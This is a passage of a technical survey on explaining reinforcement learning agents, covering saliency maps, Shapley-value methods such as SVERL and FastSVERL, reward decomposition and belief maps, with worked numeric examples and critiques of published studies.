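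The formula also has difficulty with features that count against the chosen action. Reducing the distance from 0.5 to 0 would raise the robot's probability of delivering from 0.65 to 0.83. Δp is then negative and the formula gives −0.46, although Puri and colleagues define their scores as lying between 0 and 1. Object removal handles this case better, because its score of −1.5 shows that distance lowers the value of delivering.

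### Features that hold a rival back

The relevance term is harder to justify for a greedy agent. In the chess position described earlier, removing a black pawn raises the value of another bishop move but not the value of the move Stockfish played. Puri and colleagues conclude that the pawn is irrelevant to the chosen move. That makes sense if we want to know how the move traps Black's rook and queen. But a greedy agent chooses by comparing values, so a feature that lowers another move's value is also a reason for the choice.

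An agent has three actions worth 2, 1 and 1, and it takes the first. Three features are each necessary for that choice, and the table shows what happens when we remove each one.

| What the feature does | Action values without it | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back the second action | 2, 4, 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Holds back both rivals equally | 2, 4, 4 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.68 |
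| Supports the first action | −0.36, 1, 1 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.63 |

Without the relevance term, the feature that holds back the second action would score 0.63, the same as the feature that supports the first. The term lowers this score to 0.55 because removing the feature changes the second action's value relative to the third's. The feature that holds back both the second and third actions gets no such reduction, even though it affects more of the other actions. The size of the reduction depends on whether the values of those two actions move together, which seems to have little to do with why the agent chose the first action.

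The discount is modest in this example, and it disappears when there are only two actions. Still, to explain why the agent preferred one action to another, it would be simpler to report the change in the gap between them. Here the gap over the second action falls from 1 to −2, so the feature was decisive.

### What the chess studies measured

Puri and colleagues tested whether SARFA maps help people solve chess puzzles. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, showing each puzzle either without a map or with one of three kinds of map.

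| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Players solved more puzzles with SARFA maps than with no map, and solved them faster. The other two kinds of map apparently made players worse. In Puri and colleagues' table, players who saw the object-removal maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map, and took longer. This contradicts their statement that these maps were marginally better than no map. The table gives no margins of error.

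The result is good evidence that SARFA maps make useful hints. When the engine has found the winning move, a map that highlights the pieces involved will help a player find it too. But helping a player find the move is different from showing how the engine chose it, since a strong player could draw equally helpful maps without knowing anything about the engine.

The second study has a similar limitation. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for the correct move in each of 100 puzzles, and Puri and colleagues took the majority view. SARFA's area under the curve was 0.92, so a random piece on the experts' list would score higher than a random piece off it about 92 per cent of the time. The full formula also did better than either Δp or K alone, so the relevance term brings the maps closer to what experts consider important.

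Huber and colleagues point out that this dataset measures agreement with human reasoning rather than fidelity to the agent. A faithful map would score badly if the engine chose the right move for a strange reason.

Puri and colleagues also describe several limits of the method. It only removes pieces, so it can't show that a move depends on a square being empty, which is often important in chess. Removing a piece can create an illegal position, and they had to make an exception for kings. The method also removes features one at a time, so it can miss two pieces that do the same job.

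### How maps change during training

Most studies map a finished agent, but mapping copies saved during training can show when a feature began to matter. Greydanus and colleagues compared copies saved ten million frames apart. In Space Invaders, the maps of half-trained agents centred on the shield in front of the ship, and the agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming. Later maps highlighted individual targets. These impressions come from selected frames and concern A3C agents, not DQNs.

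Chen and colleagues trained four DQNs for different lengths of time, and the networks won 0, 8, 49 and 90 out of 100 test games of Pac-Man. They then compared each network's moves with the moves suggested by different kinds of object. Even in the network that never won, the moves suggested by the ghosts matched the agent's choices about as well as in the better networks. Chen and colleagues concluded that the agent learns to avoid ghosts before it learns to eat food. The match for frightened ghosts, which Pac-Man can eat for points, improved as the success rate rose.

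This account of how the agent learned is reasonable, but it is based on only one network for each stage. A single update can change the greedy action in almost a tenth of states, so another network saved at about the same time might give somewhat different results.

Beylier and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they tracked each object's share of the map in ten agents per algorithm. In Breakout, agents trained with all four algorithms at first came to rely less on the bricks and score display and more on the ball and paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that predicts the distribution of returns, then went back to relying on the bricks, whose share eventually reached about 60 per cent. For A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly, the bricks' share remained about 20 per cent.

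Part of this difference could arise because a DQN's outputs predict future reward, which depends on the remaining bricks whichever way the agent moves.

Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks to see whether this affected the agents' behaviour. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost most of their score, and at some points in training almost all, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the agents. The bricks therefore influence the value-based agents' choices, although the test doesn't show whether 60 per cent is the right measure of that influence. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the reliance on bricks to the stored experience from which these agents learn. They also found this reliance with three other kinds of map, so it is unlikely to be an artefact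 of one method.

Agents that relied heavily on the bricks did not always play poorly. DQN levelled off at a score of about 200 in Breakout, but QR-DQN reached about 400, similar to A2C and PPO. The final scores alone gave no reason to expect QR-DQN to fail when the bricks changed colour.

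## Shapley values for actions, returns and predictions

Removing one feature at a time can miss features that do the same job, such as the self-driving car's two obstacle sensors. The Shapley value avoids this because it is calculated by removing features in every combination. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants.

### Averaging over every order

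Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and a bill needs a majority. Suppose the parties declare their support one after another. Whichever party comes second turns a minority into a majority, and each party comes second in two of the six possible orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of one third, despite their different sizes.

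To explain an agent, we treat its features as the parties. Let v(C) be the output of interest, such as an action value or a value gap, when only the features in the set C are known. With n features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that does not contain feature i, and |C| is the number of features in C. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in C come before i.

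The office robot's table of value gaps makes a convenient two-feature case. Starting from a low battery and no dirt, the battery added 0.9 to the gap between cleaning and driving to the dock if it changed first and 1.46 if it changed second, while the dirt added 1.14 or 1.7. If the starting readings stand for missing features, the Shapley values are

Battery: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1.46 = 1.18

Dirt: ½ × 1.14 + ½ × 1.7 = 1.42

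They add up to the whole rise of 2.6. For the car, the same formula gives each obstacle sensor half the credit for braking.

Shapley proved that no other formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the difference between the output with all features known and the output with none known.
- **Linearity:** the shares of a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sums of their shares.
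- **Symmetry:** two features that always make the same difference get the same share.
- **Nullity:** a feature that never makes a difference gets nothing.

The linearity of Shapley values is especially useful for explaining a greedy agent, which chooses actions by comparing their values. A feature's share of Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) is its share of Q(s,a) minus its share of Q(s,b), so subtracting the Shapley values for two outputs of a DQN explains the gap between them.

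The uniqueness proof takes v(C) as given. But a network cannot run with an input left out, so someone has to decide what v(C) means, and different choices give different Shapley values.

### What to assume about a missing feature

The office robot example used fixed readings in place of the missing features. Averaging over many states is more common, and there are two ways to do it. Conditional averaging uses only states that match the current one on all the known features. Marginal averaging keeps the known readings and fills in the rest from randomly chosen states, even if the resulting combination could not occur.

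In the warehouse robot example, energy use u always equals 1 − b, where b is the battery charge. Suppose the charge is 0.9 in half of the robot's states and 0.5 in the other half, and the distance d is always 0.5. The robot has learned the gap −2 + 4b − 2d, which does not include u. At a charge of 0.9 the gap is 0.6, and its average over all the robot's states is −0.2, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.8 among the features.

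Under conditional averaging, an energy use of 0.1 and a battery charge of 0.9 give the same information, because the two always occur together. Knowing either one raises the average gap from −0.2 to 0.6, so each gets half of the increase, 0.4. Under marginal averaging, knowing only the energy use leaves the average at −0.2, so the battery charge gets all 0.8.

Now suppose another robot has learned 2b − 2u − 2d, which gives the same gap in every state that either robot meets.

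| Robot | Averaging | Battery | Energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores energy use | Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ignores energy use | Marginal | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uses both readings | Conditional | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Uses both readings | Marginal | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Conditional averaging cannot distinguish the two robots because it only uses their outputs in states that occur. Marginal averaging can, but only by evaluating impossible states, such as a charge of 0.9 with an energy use of 0.5. Training never corrects a neural network's output for such a state, so it could be almost anything. If a network gave a gap of 10 in that state and matched the first robot everywhere else, the marginal shares would be 3.15 for the battery and −2.35 for energy use, although the robot would behave exactly as before.

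Beechey and colleagues cite Sundararajan and Najmi, and Janzing and colleagues, in support of marginal averaging. Both groups argue that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. Supporters of conditional averaging respond that a feature's share should reflect the information it carries, even if the model gets that information from another feature. Beechey and colleagues mostly use conditional averaging. They argue that an agent's response to an impossible state has no clear meaning, and that networks make at least some use of nearly every input, so features with no effect are rare.

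The objection to impossible states is strong. The argument about rarity is weaker, because conditional averaging can give a barely used feature as large a share as the feature that drives the choice. The right method probably depends on the question. A supervisor who wants to know whether the robot relies on its energy meter needs marginal averaging, while conditional averaging is better for finding which readings are enough to predict the robot's actions.

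Some researchers avoid averaging by training a new agent on each subset of features, but that agent solves a different problem and may behave quite differently. Others replace missing readings with a special value, but an agent trained without that value has not learned how to respond to it.

### SVERL's three games

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which Beechey and colleagues introduced in 2023 and extended in 2025, calculates separate Shapley values for behaviour, outcome and prediction. The behaviour game divides the probability of an action, which for a greedy agent is 0 or 1. The outcome game divides the agent's expected return when it lacks some features of the current state but sees all the features of later states. The prediction game divides the estimated value of the state, which for a greedy agent is its highest action value. All three average over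 the states the agent visits, weighted by how often it visits them.

In their road-sign example, a car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn has a reward of −1 and reaching the destination has a reward of 10, with no discounting, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table gives the shares, which are the same for direction and distance.

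| Sign | Choice of turn | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 each | 0 each | −0.25 each |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 each | +2.5 each | +0.25 each |

The car turns right at one of its two junctions, so the probability of turning right is 0.5 when neither feature is known. Because the car meets only two signs, knowing either feature identifies the junction and raises the probability to 1. Each feature's Shapley value is half of this increase, or 0.25.

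Both turns at the first junction are equally good, so the return from there is 8 whatever the car can read. The predicted return averages 8.5 over both junctions, and reading the sign at the first junction lowers the prediction to 8. At the second junction, a right turn takes the car off the map and gives a return of −1. A car that couldn't read the sign there would turn either way with equal probability and get an average return of 4. Reading the sign raises that to 9, a gain of 5.

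The first sign therefore contributes positively to the car's choice, nothing to its return and negatively to its predicted return. Someone who used the predicted return to explain the turn would conclude that the sign worked against turning.

The share of 0.25 for distance is questionable, because this car follows the arrows and ignores the distances. Distance gets credit under conditional averaging only because it reveals which way the arrow points. Beechey and colleagues also calculate the shares assuming that the car turns at random whenever it can't see the arrow. Direction then gets 0.5 and distance gets 0, which is also what marginal averaging would give.

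The shares also depend on what the agent does elsewhere. If both signs pointed right, the car would turn right at every junction, so its average probability of turning right would be 1 and neither feature would get any credit for the choice.

Two larger examples show the same difference between explaining a choice and explaining a prediction. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the agent must guess a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA, learns that one letter is in the right place, and guesses BA next. The clue from the first guess has a large positive Shapley value for the choice and for the return, because it narrows down the possible codes. But its Shapley value for the predicted return is large and negative, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

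The other example is an agent that learned to play Minesweeper by Q-learning on a four-by-four grid with two mines. In one position, only one opened square had a number that determined where the second mine was. This square got the largest share for both the choice and the return. The shares for the predicted return were positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, so they mostly reflected how far the game had progressed.

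Beechey and colleagues warn that Shapley values don't reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and that people tend to build stories around the values. They give an example from their own 2023 paper, in which they accidentally swapped the shares for a taxi's x and y coordinates and still found an explanation for the result, because they looked at only some of the terms in the sum.

### Does the value gap solve the tic-tac-toe problem?

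In the earlier tic-tac-toe game, where every position leads to a draw, no square gets any credit for the predicted return. SVERL's outcome game instead gives the largest shares to the opponent's two squares in the line the agent has to block. A trained network's state values would not all be exactly zero, but the prediction game would then divide the network's errors among the squares.

This result concerns state values, but the action values do differ. Blocking leads to a draw, worth 0, and any other move leads to a loss. If the reward for losing is −1, blocking is worth 1 more than any other move.

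To see how the gap would be divided, suppose it is 1 when the opponent holds both of the other squares in the line and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the opponent holds each of these squares in half of all positions, independently. The average gap is then 0.25. It rises to 0.5 when we know that the opponent holds one of the squares, and to 1 when we know that the opponent holds both. Each square gets

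½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.375

Attributing the gap avoids the problem here. Shapley values are linear, so each square's credit for the gap is the difference between its credits for the two moves' values. Blocking is worth 0 in every position, so the squares get no credit for its value. All the credit comes from the value of the rejected move, which each of the opponent's squares lowers by 0.375.

However, the shares add up to the gap minus its average, which can be misleading, as the road signs show. At the first junction, turning right and turning left are both worth 8, so the gap is 0. At the second, turning right is worth 10 less than turning left, so the gap is −10 and the average gap is −5. Direction and distance therefore each get +2.5 at the first junction, although the two turns are equally good. The positive shares only mean that turning right compares better with turning left here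 than it does on average. An explanation of a gap should therefore include the average, in this case −5 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 0.

The choice of reference positions also matters. If we averaged only over positions where the agent has to make this block, the gap would be 1 in all of them and every square would again get a Shapley value of 0. In many positions, one of the two moves is illegal because the square is already full. A DQN still outputs a value for the illegal move, but that value may be meaningless. Leaving those positions out is safer, although it changes the average.

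### The cost, and learning an approximation

Exact Shapley values require v(C) for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets. The Minesweeper grid has 16 features, which give 65,536 subsets, and about 175,000 states to average over. Beechey and colleagues describe this as the feasible limit for exact calculation. Thirty features would have more than a billion subsets, and exact calculation is infeasible for the 28,224 inputs of a DQN's Atari screen unless someone first groups the pixels into a few objects.

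A common shortcut is to sample some of the feature orders at random. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the sampling has to be repeated for every new state and every change in the policy. Their method, FastSVERL, instead trains neural networks to predict the Shapley values.

For behaviour, one network learns v(C) by predicting the agent's action probabilities from states in which an out-of-range value replaces the hidden features. Many states look the same once some features are hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities over those states, which is what conditional averaging requires. The out-of-range value isn't a problem here because this network, unlike the agent, is trained on inputs that contain it.

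Another network outputs a share for each feature. Its training reduces the squared error

[ v(C) − v(∅) − Σ φ_i ]²

where ∅ means that no features are known and the sum covers the features in C. In other words, the shares of any group of features should add up to the change that the group produces. No set of shares can usually achieve this for every group, so the training weights the groups by size in a way that leads to the Shapley values. A final correction spreads any shortfall in the total equally over the features.

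In the office robot example, the battery alone raises the gap by 0.9 and the dirt alone by 1.14, so the network would learn these shares. They add up to 2.04, which is 0.56 short of the full rise of 2.6. Adding half of the shortfall to each gives 1.18 and 1.42, the exact Shapley values.

Beechey and Şimşek checked their method against exact values for a DQN agent in a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for all three quantities reported in their main test: the averages for behaviour, the averages for outcomes and the Shapley values for outcomes. This is encouraging, but a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would be large next to a Shapley value of 0.25. Errors also accumulated from one network to the next, so the final Shapley values were less accurate when they relied on learned averages than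 on exact ones.

They then trained the behaviour networks on much larger versions of the game.

| Features | Number of states (at least) | Updates to learn the averages | Updates to learn the shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

The training effort hardly changed as the game grew. But nobody can compute the exact shares for games of this size, so the results don't show that the learned shares are right. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low error for the second network only means that it explains the first network's averages well. In one position they show from the largest game, the unused rows of the board had almost no influence and the most informative recent guesses had the most. A sensible player would expect this, which makes the learned shares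 plausible but doesn't show that they are accurate.

In a separate grid world, the number of updates grew roughly polynomially with the number of states. It barely depended on the number of features when the number of states was fixed, but in practice adding features usually adds states.

Training an explanation on an agent's old experience is harder because an earlier policy chose the actions. Beechey and Şimşek correct for this by weighting each stored step by the probability that the current policy would take the recorded action, divided by the action's probability under the policy that took it. This lowered the error, though not to the level they achieved with fresh data. For a greedy agent, the weight is zero whenever the recorded action differs from the current greedy action, so the method may discard a lot of the data.

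They also tried training the explanation alongside the agent. The error jumped when the agent improved quickly if the explanation got only one or two updates for each update to the agent, but it stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. This test used explanations of the predicted return. Explanations of a greedy choice might be harder to keep up to date, because one update can change which action is greedy in many states where the top values are nearly tied, while hardly changing the values.

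A variant that takes less computation omits the first network. Instead of each average, it uses the agent's output in one random state that matches the current one on the known features. This estimate is noisy but correct on average. In the small Mastermind game, the variant roughly halved the training time and was as accurate as training on exact averages. Matching states are easy to find in that game, which has only 53 states, but with continuous sensor readings, hardly any two stored states will match exactly. Beechey and Şimşek name this sparseness as a key challenge. They have not yet tested whether the explanations help people.

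### Counterfactual Shapley values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, directly attribute either the value gap between the best action and one specified alternative or the average gap between the best action and all the others. To find v(C), they train on each subset of the features and use the resulting action values. They set v(∅), the value with no features known, to 0.

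One of their examples is a small grid where each move gives a reward of -2, reaching the goal gives 15, and the best move is always to the right. The features are the agent's row and column. In the top left cell, the shares are as follows.

| Target | Row | Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of moving right | 3.2 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Value of moving up | 3.2 | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Value gap | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

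The row cancels out of the gap, just as parcel value did for the warehouse robot. The column gets all the credit, which makes sense because moving right changes the column.

It is less clear why the row should get 3.2 of the value of moving right, since this value is about 11 in all three rows of the first column. This is probably because the value of knowing nothing, v(∅), is set to 0. Suppose training on the column alone gives the full value of 11 and training on the row alone gives 6.4. The formula then produces exactly the shares in the table, and the row's 3.2 is half the difference between 6.4 and 0. If v(∅) were the average value over all states, much of this credit would disappear.

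Shi and colleagues argue that attributing the value of a single action can be misleading, since the row sometimes gets more credit than the column even for the best action. But the figures they quote are for the second-best action in their table. For the best action, the column has the larger share in every cell. The case for attributing the gap doesn't depend on this claim, because the row's 3.2 is irrelevant to the choice even if it is smaller than the column's share.

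A feature's share of the gap can be negative. In the bottom left cell, the gap over one rival is also 2.0, but the row gets −1.2 and the column 3.2. In a taxi game, where the best action is to drop off a passenger who has arrived, the four average shares add up to about −1.5. The gap between the best action and its rivals can't be negative, so these shares can't account for it unless v(∅) was well above zero.

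Retraining is also a doubtful way to explain a particular agent, because it measures what could be learned from each subset of features, which may have little to do with how the original agent used them. It requires a training run for every subset, so it is practical only for a handful of features. Because Shapley values are linear, a simpler way to reach the same target is to calculate ordinary Shapley values for both actions with the original network and subtract them.

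### SHAP in an industrial controller

Most applied studies use SHAP, a software package by Lundberg and Lee that estimates Shapley values with marginal averaging. Beechey and colleagues found that several studies had applied it to an agent's value function, but this explains a prediction, not the agent's behaviour. Others had applied it to the number that encodes the chosen action. Averaging these numbers can produce meaningless results when the actions are separate options. For example, if 0 means brake, 1 means keep going and 2 means move left, the average of braking and moving left is 1, which means keep going.

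*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies SHAP to an agent that controls the air compressors of a tool factory. The agent learned its policy with PPO in a simulation based on about two weeks of factory data. On a representative day of recorded demand, it used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller. The agent's inputs are the air pressure, forecasts of demand over the next few seconds and the current level of each compressor, and its outputs are the compressor settings.

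Bezold and colleagues apply SHAP to the sum of these settings, so their analysis explains behaviour and involves no action values. They drew 1,024 random states to fill in missing features and calculated shares for another 120. Pressure had the largest average share, usually followed by the nearest demand forecast, while the compressors' own levels had much smaller average shares. Low pressure raised the total output and high pressure lowered it, as they should.

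That last finding may partly reflect the choice of target. If a reading leads the agent to turn one compressor down by 0.2 and another up by 0.2, the sum stays the same, so the reading gets no credit. Separate Shapley values for each compressor would show whether the current levels affect how the agent divides the work.

This study averages the absolute shares, which shows how strongly a feature matters but not in which direction. Averaging the signed shares would not have shown the direction either. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional averaging over the states an agent visits, every feature's average signed share is zero for both behaviour and prediction, because the shares measure departures from the average.

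Bezold and colleagues compared the SHAP results with gradients, which gave a similar ranking in most versions of the system. In one version with three compressors, SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast, but the gradients did not. The researchers also varied the forecast at several fixed pressures and recorded the agent's settings. This check is more direct because it requires no averaging over missing features. It confirmed that the agent generally produces more air when forecast demand is higher.

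Bezold and colleagues repeated the SHAP analysis on an agent that had completed only five training iterations. The level of one compressor ranked as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They call this an incorrect identification and conclude that attributions are meaningful only if the agent has learned plausible control logic. But the barely trained agent may have responded most to that compressor's level, in which case SHAP correctly described a bad policy. Engineers who dismiss an attribution because it looks implausible could miss the kind of fault they are looking for.

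## Splitting a value into rewards and expected futures

Attributing a choice to the inputs shows what the agent responded to, but not which rewards it expected. For example, the battery charge adds 3.6 to the gap between the linear warehouse robot's values for delivering and recharging. This could be because a well-charged robot earns more delivery fees, or because it spends less energy on trips to the charger. To find out which, a supervisor would have to split the action values by reward instead of by input.

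### One action value for each type of reward

Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, mention an agent for the video game Dota 2 whose reward has more than ten, including kills, deaths and net worth. An ordinary agent receives only the total. With reward decomposition, the agent receives each term separately and learns an action value Q_c for each reward type c. It adds these up and takes the action with the highest total:

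Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Subtracting the parts for a rival action b gives one difference per reward type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation. The differences add up to the value gap.

Suppose the warehouse robot earns delivery fees and pays penalties for lateness, energy use and wear. Its gap of 0.6 might split into +2.0 for fees, +0.4 for lateness, −1.5 for energy and −0.3 for wear. The fee term is positive for delivering, even though the parcel's value cancels out of the gap, because delivering now leaves time for more parcels.

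Each Q_c is itself an action value, so one can also attribute it to the inputs. The next table does this with made-up numbers that sum to the input shares given earlier. Parcel value is zero in every row.

| Reward type | Constant | Battery | Distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | −0.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Lateness | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Energy | −1.2 | 0.9 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Wear | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
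| Total | −2.0 | 3.6 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

Three quarters of the battery's share comes from fees, which answers the supervisor's question.

### The shortest sufficient reason

Ten or more differences are harder to read than four, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which has two parts. The first is the smallest set of favourable reward types whose differences add up to more than the total of the objections. The robot's objections total 1.8, so this set contains only fees, at 2.0.

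The second part shows why everything in the first set is necessary. It contains the fewest objections whose sum exceeds that of the first set without its smallest member. For the robot, removing that member leaves nothing, so one objection is enough, and the rule picks the largest. The explanation is then that the robot delivers for the fees despite the energy cost.

The explanation isn't always shorter than the full list. If the energy objection were 1.9 instead of 1.5, the objections would total 2.2, and it would take both fees and lateness (2.4) to outweigh them. Fees alone would still outweigh the energy objection, so the second part would have to include wear too.

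*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing in the Atari game Gopher, where the player protects a garden. The part of the reward that concerns the gopher favours moving left without firing by 0.396, and the part that concerns the ground opposes it by 0.047. The gopher part outweighs the ground part, so it is a sufficient reason by itself for that choice.

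These explanations depend on how the designers group the rewards. If the warehouse's designers had combined fees and energy costs into a single type called profit, the difference in profit would be +0.5. The explanation would then be that the robot delivers for profit despite the wear, which would leave out the biggest trade-off in the decision, between fees and energy costs.

### Why the parts must share a policy

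The parts describe what the agent expects only if it learns all of them for the same policy. In the method Juozapaitis and colleagues recommend, each part has its own version of the Q-learning update:

Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a*) − Q_c(s,a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of type c, and a* is the action with the highest *total* value in the next state s′. Every part uses the same a*, so each estimates how much reward of its type the agent will collect by following the overall greedy policy.

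An earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), lets each part use the action that is best for its own type of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail in Cliffworld, a small grid with gold worth 10 and a treasure worth 15 that ends the episode. When the HRA agent reaches the cell just below the treasure, it keeps walking into the wall on its right until time runs out.

Going up would earn 15 immediately. Going right walks the agent into a wall and leaves it in the same cell. The treasure part of going right is the value if the agent goes up next, which is 14.85 with a discount factor of 0.99. The gold part is the value if it goes to fetch the gold next instead. If the gold part is more than 0.15, the total for going right exceeds 15, so the agent goes right. It then faces the same choice and repeats the mistake.

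The split still correctly explains the HRA agent's choice, since the agent does compare these totals and walks into the wall because of the gold part. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the fault by looking at the parts. But the parts are useless as forecasts, because the agent will never collect the predicted gold.

A third method, based on the SARSA algorithm, uses the action the agent takes next, even when that action is random. The parts then share a policy, but it is the exploring policy from training, not the greedy policy that people later want to explain. Reducing the random moves doesn't solve this, because an explanation also needs accurate values for rejected actions, which the agent must explore to learn.

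Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, when action values are stored in a table, their method converges to an optimal policy and to the correct parts under the usual conditions for Q-learning. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they could calculate the correct parts in Cliffworld. There, the average error fell to nearly zero for their network version and the SARSA version but remained large for HRA.

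### Faults that the total would hide

Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, has a more complicated reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues split it into eight types: a crash penalty, a landing bonus, two fuel costs and four shaping rewards for things such as low speed and closeness to the pad. Their agent learned to land safely, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance were sufficient to explain why it preferred to fire the main engine near the pad. The crash penalty hardly mattered to that decision or to most others.

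Potential-based shaping should cancel out of the gap between two actions' values. If a shaping reward separates the actions, either the designers used another form of shaping or the learned values are wrong, and neither is visible in the total action value.

Splitting the value by reward type also exposed a numerical fault. In the HRA agent, some reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty, had large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. An engineer can automatically check the sign of a penalty's value, but only if the agent learns that value separately.

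Splitting a reward requires knowing its terms. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the code of the reward function, identifies its components and rewrites the function to return them separately. It would be easy to check that the new components add up to the original reward at every recorded step, but harder to check whether they are meaningful.

### Two futures with the same value

A split by reward type doesn't show how the agent expects to earn the rewards. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, asked whether anyone could use a trained agent's action values to work out the future it intends.

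In their example, the agent makes two moves. The first earns no reward and leads to state s₁ or s₂. In either state, the agent can then choose a move that earns 2 or one that earns 1. There is no discounting, so both options for the first move are worth 2, and so is the starting state. That value alone doesn't show whether the agent is heading for the reward beyond s₁ or the one beyond s₂.

Yau and colleagues conclude that if a problem has several optimal policies, no method applied after training can recover the intended future. They call this obstacle "value ambiguity". It also rules out predicting an agent's future from the behaviour of earlier agents with similar values.

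The theorem is narrower than its wording suggests. Its proof is this one example, so it shows that no method always works, but it doesn't show that every method fails in every problem with several optimal policies. The theorem also assumes that the explainer has only the values. Someone who knows where each move leads and how the agent breaks the tie at the start could follow the greedy actions through the example.

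The theorem does not cover problems with a single optimal policy. A value alone can be ambiguous in those problems too, since a value of 2 could come from a guaranteed reward of 2 or from equal chances of 4 and 0.

Ties cause a similar problem for reward decomposition. Suppose one route earns 2 points in fees and another earns a 2-point bonus for punctuality. The total is the same, but the split between fees and punctuality depends on which route the agent will take, so no split is uniquely correct until something breaks the tie.

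### Belief maps

Because the information is missing from the values, Yau and colleagues record it during training. For each state and action they keep a belief map, H(s,a), which stores how many times the agent expects to visit every state–action pair in the future, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s,a), they update the map in the same way:

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α [ 1(s,a) + γ H(s′,a*) − H(s,a) ]

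The term 1(s,a) is a map with a 1 for the current state and action and a 0 everywhere else, and a* is the greedy action in s′.

A belief map is consistent with the action values if multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up the results gives the action value:

Σ H(s,a)[x,u] · R(x,u) = Q(s,a)

The sum runs over every state x and action u, and R(x,u) is the reward for taking u in x. The reward must depend only on the state and the action.

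The office robot starts with α = 0.2, γ = 0.9, and zeros in all its tables. It cleans a patch in state s and earns 1, so Q(s, clean) rises to 0.2. The map for that action now contains 0.2 of a visit to cleaning in s. Later the robot searches in state t, earns nothing and arrives in s. Q(t, search) becomes 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. Its map contains 0.2 of a visit to searching in t, which has a reward of 0, and 0.036 of a visit to cleaning in s, which has a reward of 1. Multiplying each visit by its reward and adding the results gives 0.036, which equals Q(t, search).

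The general proof is by induction. If every value and map starts at zero, the two sides of the condition are equal. Each update then changes both sides by the same amount, so they stay equal throughout training, even while the action values are still wrong. If the maps start with random numbers, the two sides may differ at first, although the maps still converge to the correct visits.

The guarantee does not extend to deep networks. Yau and colleagues point out that a network's random initial weights break the starting condition. The induction step would also fail, because the networks for Q and H generalise differently, so an update in one state can change their outputs for other states by mismatched amounts. Yau and colleagues warn that a deep network's belief map could give engineers the wrong idea of an agent's intention and lead them to "correct" behaviour that was fine.

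A belief map can be more useful than running the agent forward in a simulator, as an example from blackjack shows. Yau and colleagues compared two agents that held 7 against a dealer's 5. One was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed set of stored experience. The second agent's belief map put too much weight on going bust after taking another card, which explains why the agent stopped drawing early. One card can't take a hand of 7 over 21, so these busts come from later draws. A forward simulation would show the agent stopping early but not why, because the simulator deals cards with their true odds rather than the odds in the stored experience.

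When the agent had to balance a pole on a cart, the belief map also differed from the simulation, covering many more future states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent receives only a coarse version of the state, divided into 162 bins, whereas the simulator follows the exact physics and produces the same path every time.

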